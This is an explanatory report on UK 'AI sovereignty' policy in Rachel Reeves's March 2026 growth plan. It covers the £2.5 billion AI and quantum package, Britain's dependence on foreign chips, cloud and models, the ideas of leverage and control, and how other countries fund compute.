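# AI sovereignty and technological dependence in Rachel Reeves's March 2026 growth plan

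## The March 2026 plan and the technology it concerns

On 17 March 2026 Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor of the Exchequer (the UK's finance minister), set out a growth plan in the Mais Lecture at Bayes Business School in London. Artificial intelligence was one of its three main subjects. Reeves wanted Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country, help British AI companies grow, and have enough computing power to protect its interests. She tied these aims to "AI sovereignty", a disputed phrase that broadly refers to a country's ability to control the parts of AI it most relies on. The government valued its AI and quantum technology package at £2.5 billion. Reeves was out of office four months later, but her successor, John Healey, kept most of the programme and added to it.

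### The lecture and its setting

Chancellors and governors of the Bank of England have long used the Mais Lecture to explain their economic thinking. Reeves first gave it in 2024 as shadow chancellor, the opposition's spokesperson on finance. That lecture was about "securonomics", according to *Chancellor chooses tech for growth in her second Mais Lecture* (2026), an analysis by techUK, the technology industry's trade body.

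Securonomics is Reeves's name for an economic policy in which an active state seeks growth that is secure against shocks. *Mais Lecture 2026* (Reeves, 2026) based the case for it on events since the 2008 financial crisis: a pandemic, war in Ukraine, an energy crisis and repeated disruption to trade. Each shock spread quickly through supply chains and affected British prices and living standards. Reeves concluded that government should choose which industries to pursue and which capabilities to protect, and should care "where things are made, and who makes them". She denied that this was protectionism. She also rejected the idea that securonomics was an insurance policy, with Britain paying more for protection but keeping the same economic model.

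When Reeves spoke, a war in Iran was pushing up energy prices. The government was working with other countries to secure the passage of oil and liquefied gas through the Strait of Hormuz, and had already stepped in to help vulnerable households that heat their homes with oil. Reeves expected inflation to rise in the following months. She said she had not planned to give the speech in such circumstances, but thought they confirmed her philosophy. Her main evidence that preparation works was that Britain imported 17% less gas in 2025 than in 2021, and that gas had less influence on the wholesale price of electricity. This made Britain less exposed to the shock, but it still had to pay the market price for the gas it bought.

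The economy was weak before the war began. Hale (2026) calculated in *Mais-day*, a response from the Resolution Foundation think tank, that output per person had risen by just 0.8% since its pre-pandemic peak. That growth took six years, but would have taken about seven months at the earlier trend. Reeves blamed low investment above all. She said Britain had ranked last in the G7 for combined public and private investment for most of the previous three decades.

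She offered three "big choices" in reply. One was regional growth, with £2.3 billion for new City Investment Funds in the North and the West Midlands and a promise to let regional leaders keep a share of some national taxes. Another was a closer relationship with the European Union, in which Britain would follow EU rules where that served its interests and treat divergence as the exception. AI and innovation made up the remaining choice, and here Reeves listed four aims:

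- to build sufficient compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI systems;
- to compete where Britain is already strong, as in AI applications, chip design and cyber security;
- to speed up adoption by businesses and public services;
- to equip workers with the skills to benefit.

Hale thought the three choices were sensible but found little new in the lecture on how to raise private investment, despite the diagnosis of low investment, and little on tax policy. Hale also doubted that the "active and strategic state" was very strategic, since the eight sectors in the government's industrial strategy account for more than a third of the economy. That objection also matters for AI sovereignty, because a state with limited money has to choose which dependencies to reduce and which to accept.

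### The AI stack and Britain's suppliers

People who work on AI policy often refer to an "AI stack", which the law firm CMS (2026) defines as the layered, interconnected set of technologies used to build, train, deploy and manage AI applications. A simple version has five layers: energy, chips, data centres, models and applications. Britain's position differs greatly between layers.

Britain has more control over energy than over the other layers. It generates most of its own electricity, chiefly from wind, gas and nuclear power. Some of the gas is imported, mainly by pipeline from Norway and by tanker from the United States, and the French state company EDF runs the working nuclear stations. Price is a bigger problem than supply, since British businesses pay some of the highest energy bills in Europe. According to *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a progress report from the Department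 for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the government had designated five AI Growth Zones by January. These are areas where it eases planning and access to power for data centres. It wants them close to low-carbon supplies, such as the small nuclear reactors planned for North Wales.

Most of the specialised processors behind large AI models come from Nvidia, an American company that designs them in California and relies on TSMC to manufacture them in Taiwan. Even Isambard-AI, the public supercomputer that opened in Bristol in 2025, runs on Nvidia hardware. Britain has no factory that could make an advanced AI chip, but it does have a strong position in licensing chip designs through Arm, a company founded in Cambridge. Chipmakers all over the world build Arm's designs into their own processors.

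Data centres house the chips, and most customers rent space on them through cloud companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held almost two thirds of the world cloud market in 2025, and the eight largest providers were all American or Chinese (House of Lords Library, 2026). Many of the data centres are in Britain, but that does not give Britain control over them. The University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI* (2026) cites researchers' estimate that Britain hosts around 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%. Overseas companies own or control much of the rest, and they or their governments could restrict its use.

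The next layer consists of models, the trained programs that produce text, code or images. American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, supply the frontier models, the most capable general models available at a given time. Google DeepMind does some of this work in London but has an American parent company. Funding is similarly concentrated. The House of Lords Library cites an April 2026 *Forbes* list of the 50 most promising private AI companies, of which 44 had their headquarters in the United States and one, the video company Synthesia, in Britain. OpenAI and Anthropic had together raised about 80% of the listed companies' venture funding.

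Applications use models for particular tasks, and Britain has more companies of its own making them. They include Synthesia and Wayve, which develops software for self-driving cars. Reeves said that British AI start-ups had raised £6 billion in venture capital in 2025, and more than half that amount in the first three months of 2026. The state, however, buys much of its software from abroad. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee has warned that many public services depend on a few large suppliers, among them Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon, and that leaving them would be slow and expensive.

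These dependencies would also cause harm at different speeds. If a chipmaker stopped selling to Britain, chips that British owners had already installed would keep working, and the harm would build up over years as the hardware aged. A model that runs on servers abroad can become unavailable the same day. Public money spent on one layer therefore does little by itself to reduce dependence in another, so it matters what the £2.5 billion was for.

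### What the £2.5 billion contained

The government published its figures on the day of the lecture in a news story, *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic ‘big choices’*. It called the package a record and divided it into £500 million for a Sovereign AI Fund, which would invest in British AI companies, and £2 billion for quantum technology. Four fifths of the money was therefore for quantum technology rather than AI. Quantum computers use the physics of very small particles and are designed to solve certain problems that ordinary computers cannot. Ministers hope they will eventually be very important, but today's AI models do not run on them.

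Much of the total was also familiar.

| Component | Amount | First announced |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign AI Fund | £500 million | June 2025, as "up to £500 million" for a Sovereign AI unit |
| Quantum research, skills and facilities over four years | Just over £1 billion | December 2025 |
| Purchases of large quantum computers | Up to £1 billion | March 2026 |

The AI money dates from the June 2025 Spending Review, in which the Treasury set departments' budgets for several years ahead. Pinsent Masons' *UK spending review*, a law firm's summary from that week, lists up to £500 million for a new Sovereign AI unit that would support "national AI champions". Civil Service World's *Spending Review* counts this as part of £2 billion for the government's wider AI action plan. Ministers announced the funding again in November 2025, when the venture capitalist James Wise became the unit's chair, according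 to techUK's *New package puts AI at the heart of national renewal package*. Kendall (2025), then technology secretary, cited it in a December letter to the Commons science committee, and DSIT cited it in its January progress report. The lecture added a launch date in April.

Schomberg (2026), in *UK’s Reeves to pledge 1 billion pounds for quantum procurement*, reported for Reuters on the eve of the speech that the Treasury said the £2 billion for quantum technology included £1 billion of earlier commitments. Wired-Gov's *UK Government announces up to £2 billion for quantum technologies* (2026) traces the earlier money to a December 2025 announcement by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research. UKRI's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* allocates £1,013 million to quantum technologies over the four financial years from April 2026.

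The press release *UK’s "Quantum leap" to help beat disease, deliver high-paid jobs* lists over £500 million for quantum computing, over £400 million for sensing and navigation, £125 million for networking, a further £205 million for sensing and navigation, £90 million for infrastructure, £20 million for skills and commercialisation, and £13.8 million for research hubs. These add up to about £1.35 billion, well above UKRI's figure, so some of them probably overlap. Part of the computing money may be older still, because *UK government announces £670 m for quantum computing*, a notice from the National Quantum Computing Centre (NQCC), records a commitment in the industrial strategy of June 2025.

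The new element is the purchasing programme, ProQure. Companies will build prototypes, the government will assess them, and the best will win orders for larger machines by the early 2030s. The government will spend up to £1 billion, depending on whether the technology works. Reeves spoke of buying from the first UK companies to succeed, whereas UKRI's *UK leads the world into the quantum age* invites proposals from companies "across the globe".

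By this count, about £1 billion of the £2.5 billion was new in March 2026, all of it for quantum computers rather than AI. techUK nevertheless welcomed the full £2.5 billion as a new investment. The adoption pledge also repeated an ambition Kendall had stated in January, to be the fastest adopter in the G7.

The headline was also a poor guide to total public spending on AI, because it left out several larger or older programmes. UKRI had allocated £1,584 million to AI over the same four years, three times the size of the Sovereign AI Fund. The Spending Review had promised up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh and £240 million for the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities. In November 2025 the government had offered up to £100 million to buy British AI chips that met a set standard. Adding these figures together could count some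 money twice, because UKRI delivers some programmes for government departments. But they do show that the money for compute, the plan's first aim, came from budgets Reeves had settled before she gave the lecture.

### From the lecture to the autumn Budget

- 17 March 2026: Reeves gave the Mais Lecture.
- April: The government launched the Sovereign AI Fund. According to the *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan* update, its first equity investment went to Callosum, an AI infrastructure company. On 16 April the Sovereign AI unit also opened a grants programme.
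- June: Ministers published an AI Hardware Plan, with £1.1 billion of public and private investment in British chip technology. In the same month the United States temporarily placed export controls on Anthropic's strongest models.
- 20 July: Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer, who had resigned as prime minister. The Prime Minister's Office's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) records that Healey became Chancellor and that Reeves left the government.
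- Also on 20 July: Burnham abolished DSIT. He divided its work three ways, as the Institute for Government explains, with science and innovation going to an enlarged business department and digital services to the culture department. Kendall left too, but Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’* reported that Kanishka Narayan stayed on as AI minister, working across the business department and the Cabinet Office.
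- 24 October: Healey announced an AI package ahead of his first Budget. Ingham (2026), in *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget*, lists £60 million more for the Sovereign AI Fund, £120 million for AISI and £165 million for biosecurity.
- 28 October: Healey delivered the Budget. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, put its funding for AI safety and British technology companies at more than £700 million.

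## What Reeves meant by AI sovereignty

Reeves used the phrase "AI sovereignty" once in the lecture, without defining it, when she set out three ways Britain could respond to AI. The country could ignore the technology and let other countries, "whose values may differ from ours", own it. It could leave AI to the market, in which case a very rich few would decide who gained. Or an active state could protect British interests "through AI sovereignty". She therefore presented AI sovereignty as a response to concentrated private wealth as well as foreign control.

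The reference to sovereignty was also easy to miss on the day. The Treasury published part of this passage in advance, in *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic ‘big choices’*, but that version ended with Britain charting its own course and did not mention sovereignty. In a written statement to Parliament, Reeves (2026) listed the Sovereign AI unit among measures to help innovative firms start and grow. Readers have to infer what she meant from the four aims in the lecture and the reasons she gave for them.

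### Four aims and a "sovereign edge"

Reeves's first aim was to have enough compute to protect British interests and "avoid excessive dependencies on others". This meant enough data centre capacity to protect sensitive data, cope with global shocks and support AI adoption at home. But she added that data centres were not an end in themselves, and she thought it mattered more to find the parts of the supply chain where Britain could win.

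Her next aim was to compete in those parts, for example AI applications, chip design and cyber security. She wanted to choose them by considering both what Britain does relatively well (its comparative advantage) and where "sovereign capabilities" would bring "maximum leverage". A country has leverage when others need something it supplies and so have a reason to treat it well.

Adoption came next, which Reeves justified by the value AI could add to businesses and public services. She put skills last but called them the most important of the four. Neither adoption nor skills makes Britain less reliant on foreign suppliers, and faster adoption could easily make it more reliant because the US leads in models. Her case for sovereignty therefore depends on compute and on the companies Britain can build.

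Reeves wanted Britain to have a "sovereign edge", meaning a group of British companies good enough to compete abroad. The state would back some of them as national champions and try to make sure they "start, scale and stay here". She contrasted this with a "sovereign wall to shelter behind", which would keep foreign technology out or replace it with British versions. She said Britain could not own the whole AI stack and should not cut itself off from technology developed elsewhere. She argued that a thriving domestic AI industry is part of national resilience because AI is becoming fundamental to the economy.

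With a wall, the country pays more every year for technology that is often worse, but it is still protected when foreign supplies stop. An edge earns money in normal times, but it may not include the product that is missing in a crisis. Reeves had already denied that securonomics was an insurance policy, and the edge is consistent with that because it is a growth policy that she expected to bring security as well.

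Reeves did not include frontier models in her list of strengths, though the list was open-ended and she also wanted British companies "at the frontier of global AI development". Of the three British successes she named (DeepMind, Wayve and Arm), only DeepMind makes frontier models, and it belongs to Google. She also counted the expansion of foreign AI laboratories in Britain as a strength.

Cost is the obvious explanation. ai@cam's *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), a report from the University of Cambridge's AI programme, puts the current cost of training an advanced model at more than £1 billion. That is twice the size of the Sovereign AI Fund. The research firm Forrester thinks it is often unrealistic and unnecessary for a country to develop its own frontier models, according to Computer Weekly's *Reeves speaks up about UK sovereign AI*.

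However, the government has not ruled the idea out. The OECD's *UK Sovereign AI Unit* (2026) lists frontier model development as part of the unit's mandate. The company Cosine has also trained a model, Lumen Sovereign, entirely in Britain on the Isambard-AI supercomputer. *AI safety and sovereignty*, a commentary by the law firm DWF, notes that Lumen is being positioned as the first British sovereign frontier model. Where the model was trained is not evidence of how it compares with the best American models.

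### From British firms to resilience

Journalists heard a simpler argument than the one in the published text. Learmouth (2026), in *Reeves tells AI entrepreneurs to come to UK amid new institute*, reported for the Press Association that Reeves wanted to scale British AI businesses to avoid excessive dependency on other countries. Learmouth also reported that she hoped investment in AI would make Britain more resilient to global shocks. In the published text, Reeves connected "excessive dependencies" to compute, and global shocks to data centre capacity. She said of companies only that a thriving industry is part of national resilience.

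The journalist's version is a fair inference, and Reeves probably believed it. But it needs every step of the following argument to hold:

1. With public help, British AI companies grow and stay in Britain.
2. These companies give Britain substitutes for foreign products, or leverage over the countries that supply them.
3. Britain then depends less on others.
4. Because it depends less, Britain copes better with shocks.

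Public money can help companies grow, but they also need customers. ai@cam gives the example of Tract, an AI platform that closed after two years. Its founders concluded that the British market was "too small, fragmented, and resistant to change". ai@cam argues that without buyers at home, British companies are likely to move abroad or sell to foreign owners. Reeves's partial answer was for government to become an early customer for new technology and to favour British bidders in critical sectors.

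Substitution is harder, because the substitute must be in the same layer of the stack as the missing product. A British application that runs on an American model stops working when the model does. A British chip designer still needs a factory in Taiwan or elsewhere to make the chips. In July 2025 ai@cam asked people from universities, industry, civil society and government to sort Britain's AI capabilities by importance and strength. They judged Britain weak in four areas critical to sovereignty: compute, foundation models (the large general models on which others build), chip manufacturing and energy. They judged it strong in research, talent, chip design and regulation.

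A policy of competing where Britain can win will mostly support areas where it is already strong. That makes commercial sense, but it leaves the worst dependencies in place. Compute is the exception, because Reeves set a separate aim for it. For the other dependencies, she was relying on leverage, which a country can gain in one layer of AI and use in another. For example, a country that cannot make its own frontier models might still make something that the companies behind them need.

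Even a large British AI industry would make the country less dependent on foreign technology only if British organisations switched to its products. ai@cam found that public services tend to buy from established technology companies, so their spending strengthens the dependence that other public spending is meant to reduce. Switching can also be difficult. Dario Maisto, an analyst at Forrester, told Computer Weekly that businesses cannot simply leave Microsoft Excel, because only Google offers an alternative to its macros, which automate spreadsheet tasks.

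Reeves did not say how much dependence would be "excessive" or how much compute would be "sufficient", so it is hard to know when the government has succeeded. Forrester suggests more precise questions for a country of Britain's size: which countries to depend on, to what extent, and on what terms.

### Four kinds of shock

Whether lower dependence makes Britain more resilient depends on the shock. For AI, it helps to distinguish four shocks: a foreign government or supplier cuts off access, energy or chips become scarce or expensive, foreign law applies to British data, or a British company is sold or moves abroad.

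Loss of access is the risk that could take effect fastest. In *We're Going To Need A Bigger Stick*, an article for the parliamentary magazine *The House*, Martin (2026) recalls that International Criminal Court officials lost their email accounts and had their bank accounts frozen when President Trump imposed sanctions on the court in 2025. Martin reports that few people expect the United States to do this to Britain, because it would also be very costly for the American economy. But the June 2026 export ban showed that Britain could lose access to particular models. Roa Powell of the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a think tank, told Martin that technology giants had also repeatedly threatened to withdraw services from countries that regulate them.

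An accident can have a similar effect. A Google Cloud outage in autumn 2026 disrupted banks, businesses and courts, according to the trade body UKAI (Koopman, 2026, *Tech bosses warn chancellor UK risks surrendering to foreign AI giants*).

British companies could reduce the harm from losing access, but only if their products were already in use or ready to take over. ai@cam compares AI with vaccines. Having AstraZeneca in Britain helped early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when other countries were restricting exports. But hospital systems that use AI need continual updates and connections to data, which a supplier could restrict without warning. A hospital could not replace such a system quickly, even if a good British one existed.

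Energy is a different problem, and British AI companies can do little about it. They buy electricity at British prices. Computer Weekly cites 2025 estimates by the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, of the annual cost of powering a 100-megawatt data centre:

| Country | Annual electricity cost |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £226.5 million |
| France | £156.3 million |
| Sweden | £67 million |
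| United States | £56.8 million |

Data centres are not eligible for the government's British Industrial Competitiveness Scheme, which cuts certain manufacturers' electricity costs by about £35 to £40 per megawatt-hour. If a 100-megawatt centre qualified and ran at full power all year, it would save £31 million to £35 million, but its bill would still be well above the French one.

These estimates also predate the Iran war. In the October *Budget 2026 speech*, Healey (2026) said that gas prices had nearly tripled since February and that oil had risen from around $70 a barrel to well over $100. Moving computing to Britain therefore makes the country less exposed to a foreign cut-off but more exposed to its own energy prices. Reeves promised cheaper energy for business but did not discuss this trade-off.

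British companies might do more to ease a shortage of chips. Several are designing processors that would use less power or do particular jobs more efficiently, so a limited supply of electricity and hardware would go further. But these designs would take years to make a difference, and a disruption to Taiwan's factories would affect them along with everyone else's.

A less visible risk is that American law can require an American company to hand over data it controls, even when the data sits on a server in Britain. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that British customers could keep their data in the country, but ai@cam questions how much sovereignty that provides, given the powers of the American authorities. *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* (2026), a guest article published by techUK, argues that control also requires the ability to check independently what an AI system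 does, wherever it runs.

This is the shock British companies could do most to soften. A foreign authority would find it much harder to reach a British-owned supplier using British-owned machines, though that protection would weaken if the supplier rented an American cloud or built up a large American business. There is already some demand for such suppliers because, as DWF points out, British organisations in defence, finance and healthcare can face legal limits on sending sensitive data abroad.

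The sale or departure of a British company would set back the plan itself. Google bought DeepMind for $400 million in 2014. Dan Howl of BCS, the professional body for computing, told Martin that the real question was what would happen when today's start-ups began to receive bids from New York and California. The companies the policy depends on attract more buyers as they succeed, so the risk of losing them grows. Ministers can block some sales or attach conditions under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, but they cannot make founders expand in Bristol instead of San Francisco. Backing many companies would reduce the harm from losing any one of them, but would leave less money for each.

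### Control, leverage and rules

Alex Shandro, a partner at the law firm A&O Shearman, read the announcement differently in comments published in Solicitors Journal's *AI adoption plans reflect global trends*. He credited Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, with popularising the idea of AI sovereignty in 2023, but called the term a misnomer if taken literally, because the AI supply chain is too complex for any country or business to own all of it. In his view, AI sovereignty is really about controlling the parts that matter most, which includes deciding where to invest, what to build or buy, whom to work with, and who looks after data, intellectual property and compute.

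Shandro then argued that adoption is Britain's "strategic choice for its AI sovereignty strategy", for two reasons. British developers depend, for now, on foreign companies for compute, so it makes sense to concentrate on using AI. AI also takes time to bring benefits, so businesses that start earlier will gain sooner. Shandro thought the industry had greatly oversold the speed of change, because businesses gain from a new technology only when they alter how they work.

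This is a good argument for adoption, but a weaker one about control. If British companies redesign their work around American models, they become more productive but also find it harder to leave. By Shandro's own definition, a business that freely chooses an American supplier is exercising control on the day it signs the contract. But it keeps that control only if it can later choose someone else. Shandro was right about the announcement's emphasis, though. In its headline that day, the Treasury promised that Britain would win the "AI adoption race", and Reeves repeated in June that adoption was "where the biggest gains lie" (*Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit*).

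Kendall, the technology secretary, gave the government's fullest definition of AI sovereignty on 28 April at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* (Kendall, 2026), she warned that five companies controlled about 70% of the world's AI compute, up from around 60% a year before. She said sovereignty meant reducing Britain's "over dependencies" and making it more resilient in its main strategic priorities, so that it had greater control and leverage over what mattered most. Britain would still use the best technology and welcome foreign investment, she said. To have real leverage, it had to become "a keystone in the global tech architecture", a partner that others could not do without.

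She proposed to achieve this by backing British companies in areas of strength and by working more closely with other middle-sized powers, including on standards for the use of AI. Her best example of an existing strength was AISI, which had just tested Anthropic's claims about the hacking abilities of its Mythos model. She also thought Britain could win 5% of the market for AI chips, worth about $50 billion a year by the early 2030s.

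A keystone is a more demanding idea than Reeves's edge because it has to be hard to replace, not just internationally competitive. The chip target doesn't meet that standard. A 5% share would bring in a lot of revenue, but buyers could get the other 95% elsewhere, so Britain would have leverage only if its share included something no one else could make.

ai@cam had drawn a further distinction before the lecture, one that it also uses to describe EU policy. Sovereignty *over* infrastructure means controlling such things as chips and data centres. Sovereignty *through* governance means using laws, standards and public institutions to shape how AI works in a country, whoever owns it. Britain can require a foreign company to meet safety or privacy rules as a condition of selling there. It can also test models, use competition law to keep markets open, and change what public bodies buy.

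Reeves said much more about infrastructure and companies than about governing AI. She discussed regulation mainly to promise that it would not hold innovation back. Kendall gave governance a larger role through AISI and shared standards. Rules alone are not enough, however, because a government can set conditions for a supplier that wants to stay but cannot force one to stay. If British hospitals and banks could not manage without a foreign company, that company's threat to leave would weaken the rules. ai@cam sees a similar danger in competing for foreign investment, which may tempt governments to offer looser regulation.

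The accounts conflict most over adoption. Shandro sees it as the sovereignty strategy. ai@cam says it helps sovereignty when it gives British suppliers customers, and harms it when public bodies buy the usual foreign products. Reeves wanted both faster adoption and more British suppliers, but she did not say which should take priority when the best product was American. Kendall came closer to answering this when she said that public services and the economy needed the best technology available.

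### Whether leverage is control

A serious objection to Kendall's account is that leverage depends on being able to withhold something, and a country has little control if withholding it would do the country too much harm. Arm is Britain's most plausible source of leverage. But ministers would need the legal power to stop it from licensing its chip designs to American customers, and doing so would damage one of Britain's most successful technology companies. The pressure would also build slowly, because chips already installed would keep working.

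Even a much stronger position may not free a country from foreign pressure. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that every manufacturer of advanced chips needs, and Howl compared its hold on AI to control of the Strait of Hormuz. Yet the Dutch government restricted ASML's sales to China after pressure from the United States. Martin reports that Nick Clegg, the former deputy prime minister who later worked for Meta, has called Britain's sovereignty debate "slightly dishonest" because of its "marginal relevance".

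The reply is that leverage works best when nobody has to use it. Taiwan benefits from its chip industry without threatening anyone, because the industry gives the United States a strong interest in the island's independence from China. Similarly, an American government would be less likely to cut Britain off if doing so would hurt American companies. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* argues more generally that a country can gain influence across the AI stack by becoming indispensable in a few parts of it. The institute defines sovereignty as the ability to act with "agency and choice" in a world where countries depend on each other. According to the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI*, Narayan, the AI minister, similarly described sovereignty as having enough leverage for Britain to make its own choices about the technologies that matter.

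This answers part of the objection, because leverage can deter a government that is weighing the costs of putting pressure on Britain. It does nothing about a technical fault or a rise in gas prices, and little about a restriction that Washington adopts for reasons unrelated to Britain. In Martin's article, the political scientist Henry Farrell, who studies how states exploit economic networks, advised smaller powers to find alternative suppliers wherever they could, and then to develop counter-leverage. That order seems right for Britain, because an alternative supplier helps whatever the cause of the disruption. Britain's leverage is also still mostly an ambition, and Kendall's speech offered no example of a concession that Britain had won through its position in AI.

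### From March to October

Ministers' language became more defensive over the year, though not steadily. On 8 June, Starmer (2026) spoke of "making sure we are sovereign" in *Prime Minister’s speech at London Tech Week 2026*, without explaining what that involved. The *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), published the same day, promised stronger British capability in the most important technologies and trusted partners to ensure resilience and access. At the AI Adoption Summit, Reeves used the word "sovereign" only in the name of the investment unit.

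The American ban had ended by 14 July, and Reeves did not mention it in her speech that evening. In *Rachel Reeves Mansion House 2026 speech*, Reeves (2026) called for "a serious plan on AI sovereignty", which meant helping British companies win "critical positions in the AI stack". In March she had talked about competing in areas of strength. This was a small but useful change, because a critical position need not be one where Britain is already strong. She also added AI to steel and shipbuilding as areas where the government could buy from British suppliers on national security grounds.

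Healey introduced another meaning of control. In *Chancellor John Healey's Growth Speech 2026* (Healey, 2026), on 7 September, he complained that deindustrialisation had made Britain more dependent on "unreliable sources", including in areas critical to its sovereignty. He was talking about the economy in general, but on AI he spoke of "public control", by which he meant oversight through bodies such as AISI and the new AI Economics Institute. This kind of control applies to British and American companies alike. Narayan took up the same theme on 12 October in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), promising to legislate where necessary and to build public institutions with the expertise to manage AI's risks. He also warned that the spread of openly available models made it impossible for Britain to be "an isolated island".

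The strongest wording about dependence came on 24 October, when Healey's AI package was announced. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says the investment "cuts UK dependence on other countries". It also promises greater control and a Britain that "isn't reliant on technologies developed elsewhere". Healey's own statement was milder, promising a "distinctively British approach" that would defend the national interest. Narayan said only that Britain could not risk relying "entirely" on foreign technology.

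The package did not match the Treasury's strongest claim. Its security measures came to £415 million, roughly two thirds of the total. They included £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Many of these measures protect Britain from the misuse of AI but do not change who supplies it. The new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive up to £200 million in credits to use models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

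Two days later UKAI, which represents more than 270 AI businesses, warned Healey that Britain could become a "vassal state" dependent on the countries that control AI infrastructure. Koopman reported that its chief executive, Tim Flagg, welcomed the Sovereign AI Fund and the hardware plan but complained that "nothing joins them together". UKAI's members would gain from more spending on British AI, but the complaint has some force. In March Reeves wanted to avoid excessive dependence, and by October the Treasury was promising that Britain would not be reliant on foreign technology. Neither chancellor had said which dependencies Britain should remove and which it could accept.

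## How other countries pursue AI sovereignty, and what Britain seeks from allies

Other governments also have to decide which AI dependencies to reduce, and many have started with compute. Most still buy the hardware from Nvidia, which did the most to spread the phrase "sovereign AI". Britain focuses more on backing companies, and hopes allies can help with what it cannot afford alone.

### How the phrase spread

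In November 2023 Nvidia told investors that many countries were "awakening to the need to invest in sovereign AI infrastructure". A country would buy its own computers, train language models on its own data and support local AI companies. According to The Stack, a technology news site, Nvidia expected this market to be worth several billion dollars over the next few years. Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* lists early partners including the Indian government, the Indian companies Infosys, Reliance and Tata, and the French cloud provider Scaleway.

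Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, took the message to heads of government. Caulfield's *NVIDIA CEO*, a post on the company's blog, reports that he told a summit in Dubai in February 2024 that every country needed to own the production of its own intelligence, and that building the infrastructure was neither very costly nor very hard. Over the previous six months he had met leaders in Canada, France, India, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore and Vietnam. He had a plain commercial interest, because national AI programmes would need more data centres and those would need Nvidia's hardware, as the South China Morning Post's *Nvidia chief sees rise of ‘sovereign AI’ infrastructure across nations* pointed out.

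By August 2026, Nvidia had changed the post's headline from "Every Country Needs Sovereign AI" to "Every Country Needs AI" and removed "sovereign" from the text, without explaining why on the page. Huang resigned in November 2026.

Huang popularised the idea, as the lawyer Alex Shandro said, but British ministers were using similar language earlier. In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government promised "sovereign capabilities" in foundation models in a press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. The taskforce was meant to help British public services and companies use such models safely. It soon turned to safety testing and eventually became AISI, which is best known for testing American models.

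Huang had talked mainly about culture, data and economic growth, but by 2026 governments were using the phrase to express a worry about coercion. In its invitation to Kendall's April speech, RUSI quoted the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, on powerful countries "using economic integration as coercion". Kendall said that each nation had its own interpretation of AI sovereignty, with some wanting to build the whole stack and others wanting institutions and rules that suited their national culture. Buying Nvidia's chips can help a country train a model in its own language, but it does much less to protect that country from American coercion.

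### What other governments are paying for

The European Union has concentrated on supercomputers. It buys them through EuroHPC, a partnership with member states and industry that The Stack says has €7 billion of public backing. Its largest machine, JUPITER, opened in Germany in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia processors. Researchers use it for work on materials, medicines and engineering as well as AI. The EU also plans a €5 billion Scaleup Europe Fund for growing technology companies, partly financed by private investors. According to *Britain's Sovereign AI Bet*, a commentary by the law firm Travers Smith, the Swedish investment firm EQT will manage the fund, which had not yet begun operating.

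India approved its IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of about 104 billion rupees over five years. The government subsidises access to processors for start-ups and researchers, and pays for models that work in Indian languages. By the end of 2025 the scheme offered more than 38,000 processors, many of them Nvidia's.

Canada set aside C$2 billion for compute in its 2024 budget. An early award of up to C$240 million went to Cohere, a Toronto company that develops its own language models. Cohere planned to spend it on capacity in a new data centre in Canada, but would still rely on an American operator, CoreWeave, and American chips.

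The United Arab Emirates has been the most ambitious in developing AI models. In 2023, a state research institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). At the Dubai summit, AI minister Omar Al Olama said the UAE was "moving aggressively" on language models and compute. In May 2025 the UAE announced a very large data centre project with OpenAI, Nvidia and other American companies. The chips need American export licences, so the US government can influence how quickly the project grows.

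| Country or bloc | Main layers | Public money | Foreign suppliers kept | Early result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Compute | €7 billion (about £6 billion) for EuroHPC | Nvidia | JUPITER opened in 2025 |
| Canada | Compute | C$2 billion (about £1.1 billion) | Nvidia, CoreWeave | Funding for Cohere's compute |
| India | Compute and models | 104 billion rupees (about £1 billion) | Nvidia | Over 38,000 processors by the end of 2025 |
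| UAE | Models and compute | No single public total | Nvidia, OpenAI | Falcon models, from 2023 |
| Britain | Companies and compute | £500 million for the Sovereign AI Fund, plus a £60 million top-up in October; up to £750 million for the Edinburgh supercomputer | Nvidia, American cloud and model companies | Fund's first investments in April 2026 |

These sums are only roughly comparable because they cover different periods and purposes. Britain's two largest items come to about £1.3 billion including the top-up, slightly more than the Canadian and Indian programmes. But Canada's programme is larger relative to its economy, which is little more than half the size of Britain's. EuroHPC's budget is several times larger, though more than 30 countries share its machines.

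The comparison is less favourable if it counts only the Sovereign AI Fund, the part of the plan that Reeves promoted most. Travers Smith calls the fund's £500 million "not transformative on its own" when spread across early-stage investments of up to £10 million. CMS agrees that the sum may look restrained, but credits the Sovereign AI unit with funding things that markets tend to neglect, such as shared datasets and automated laboratories. These can lower costs for many companies.

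The EU, Canada and India mainly pay for computing capacity, while Britain has made investment in companies a central part of its policy. Publicly owned hardware gives a country some protection that shares in a start-up do not, because it keeps working if suppliers cut the country off. Even so, Europe couldn't easily expand or replace its JUPITER supercomputer after a cut-off.

None of these governments buys enough from Nvidia to have much influence over it. Customers with headquarters in the United States accounted for $149.6 billion, or almost 70%, of the company's $216 billion revenue in the financial year to January 2026, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). If chips ran short, British and European programmes would be competing with much richer American buyers.

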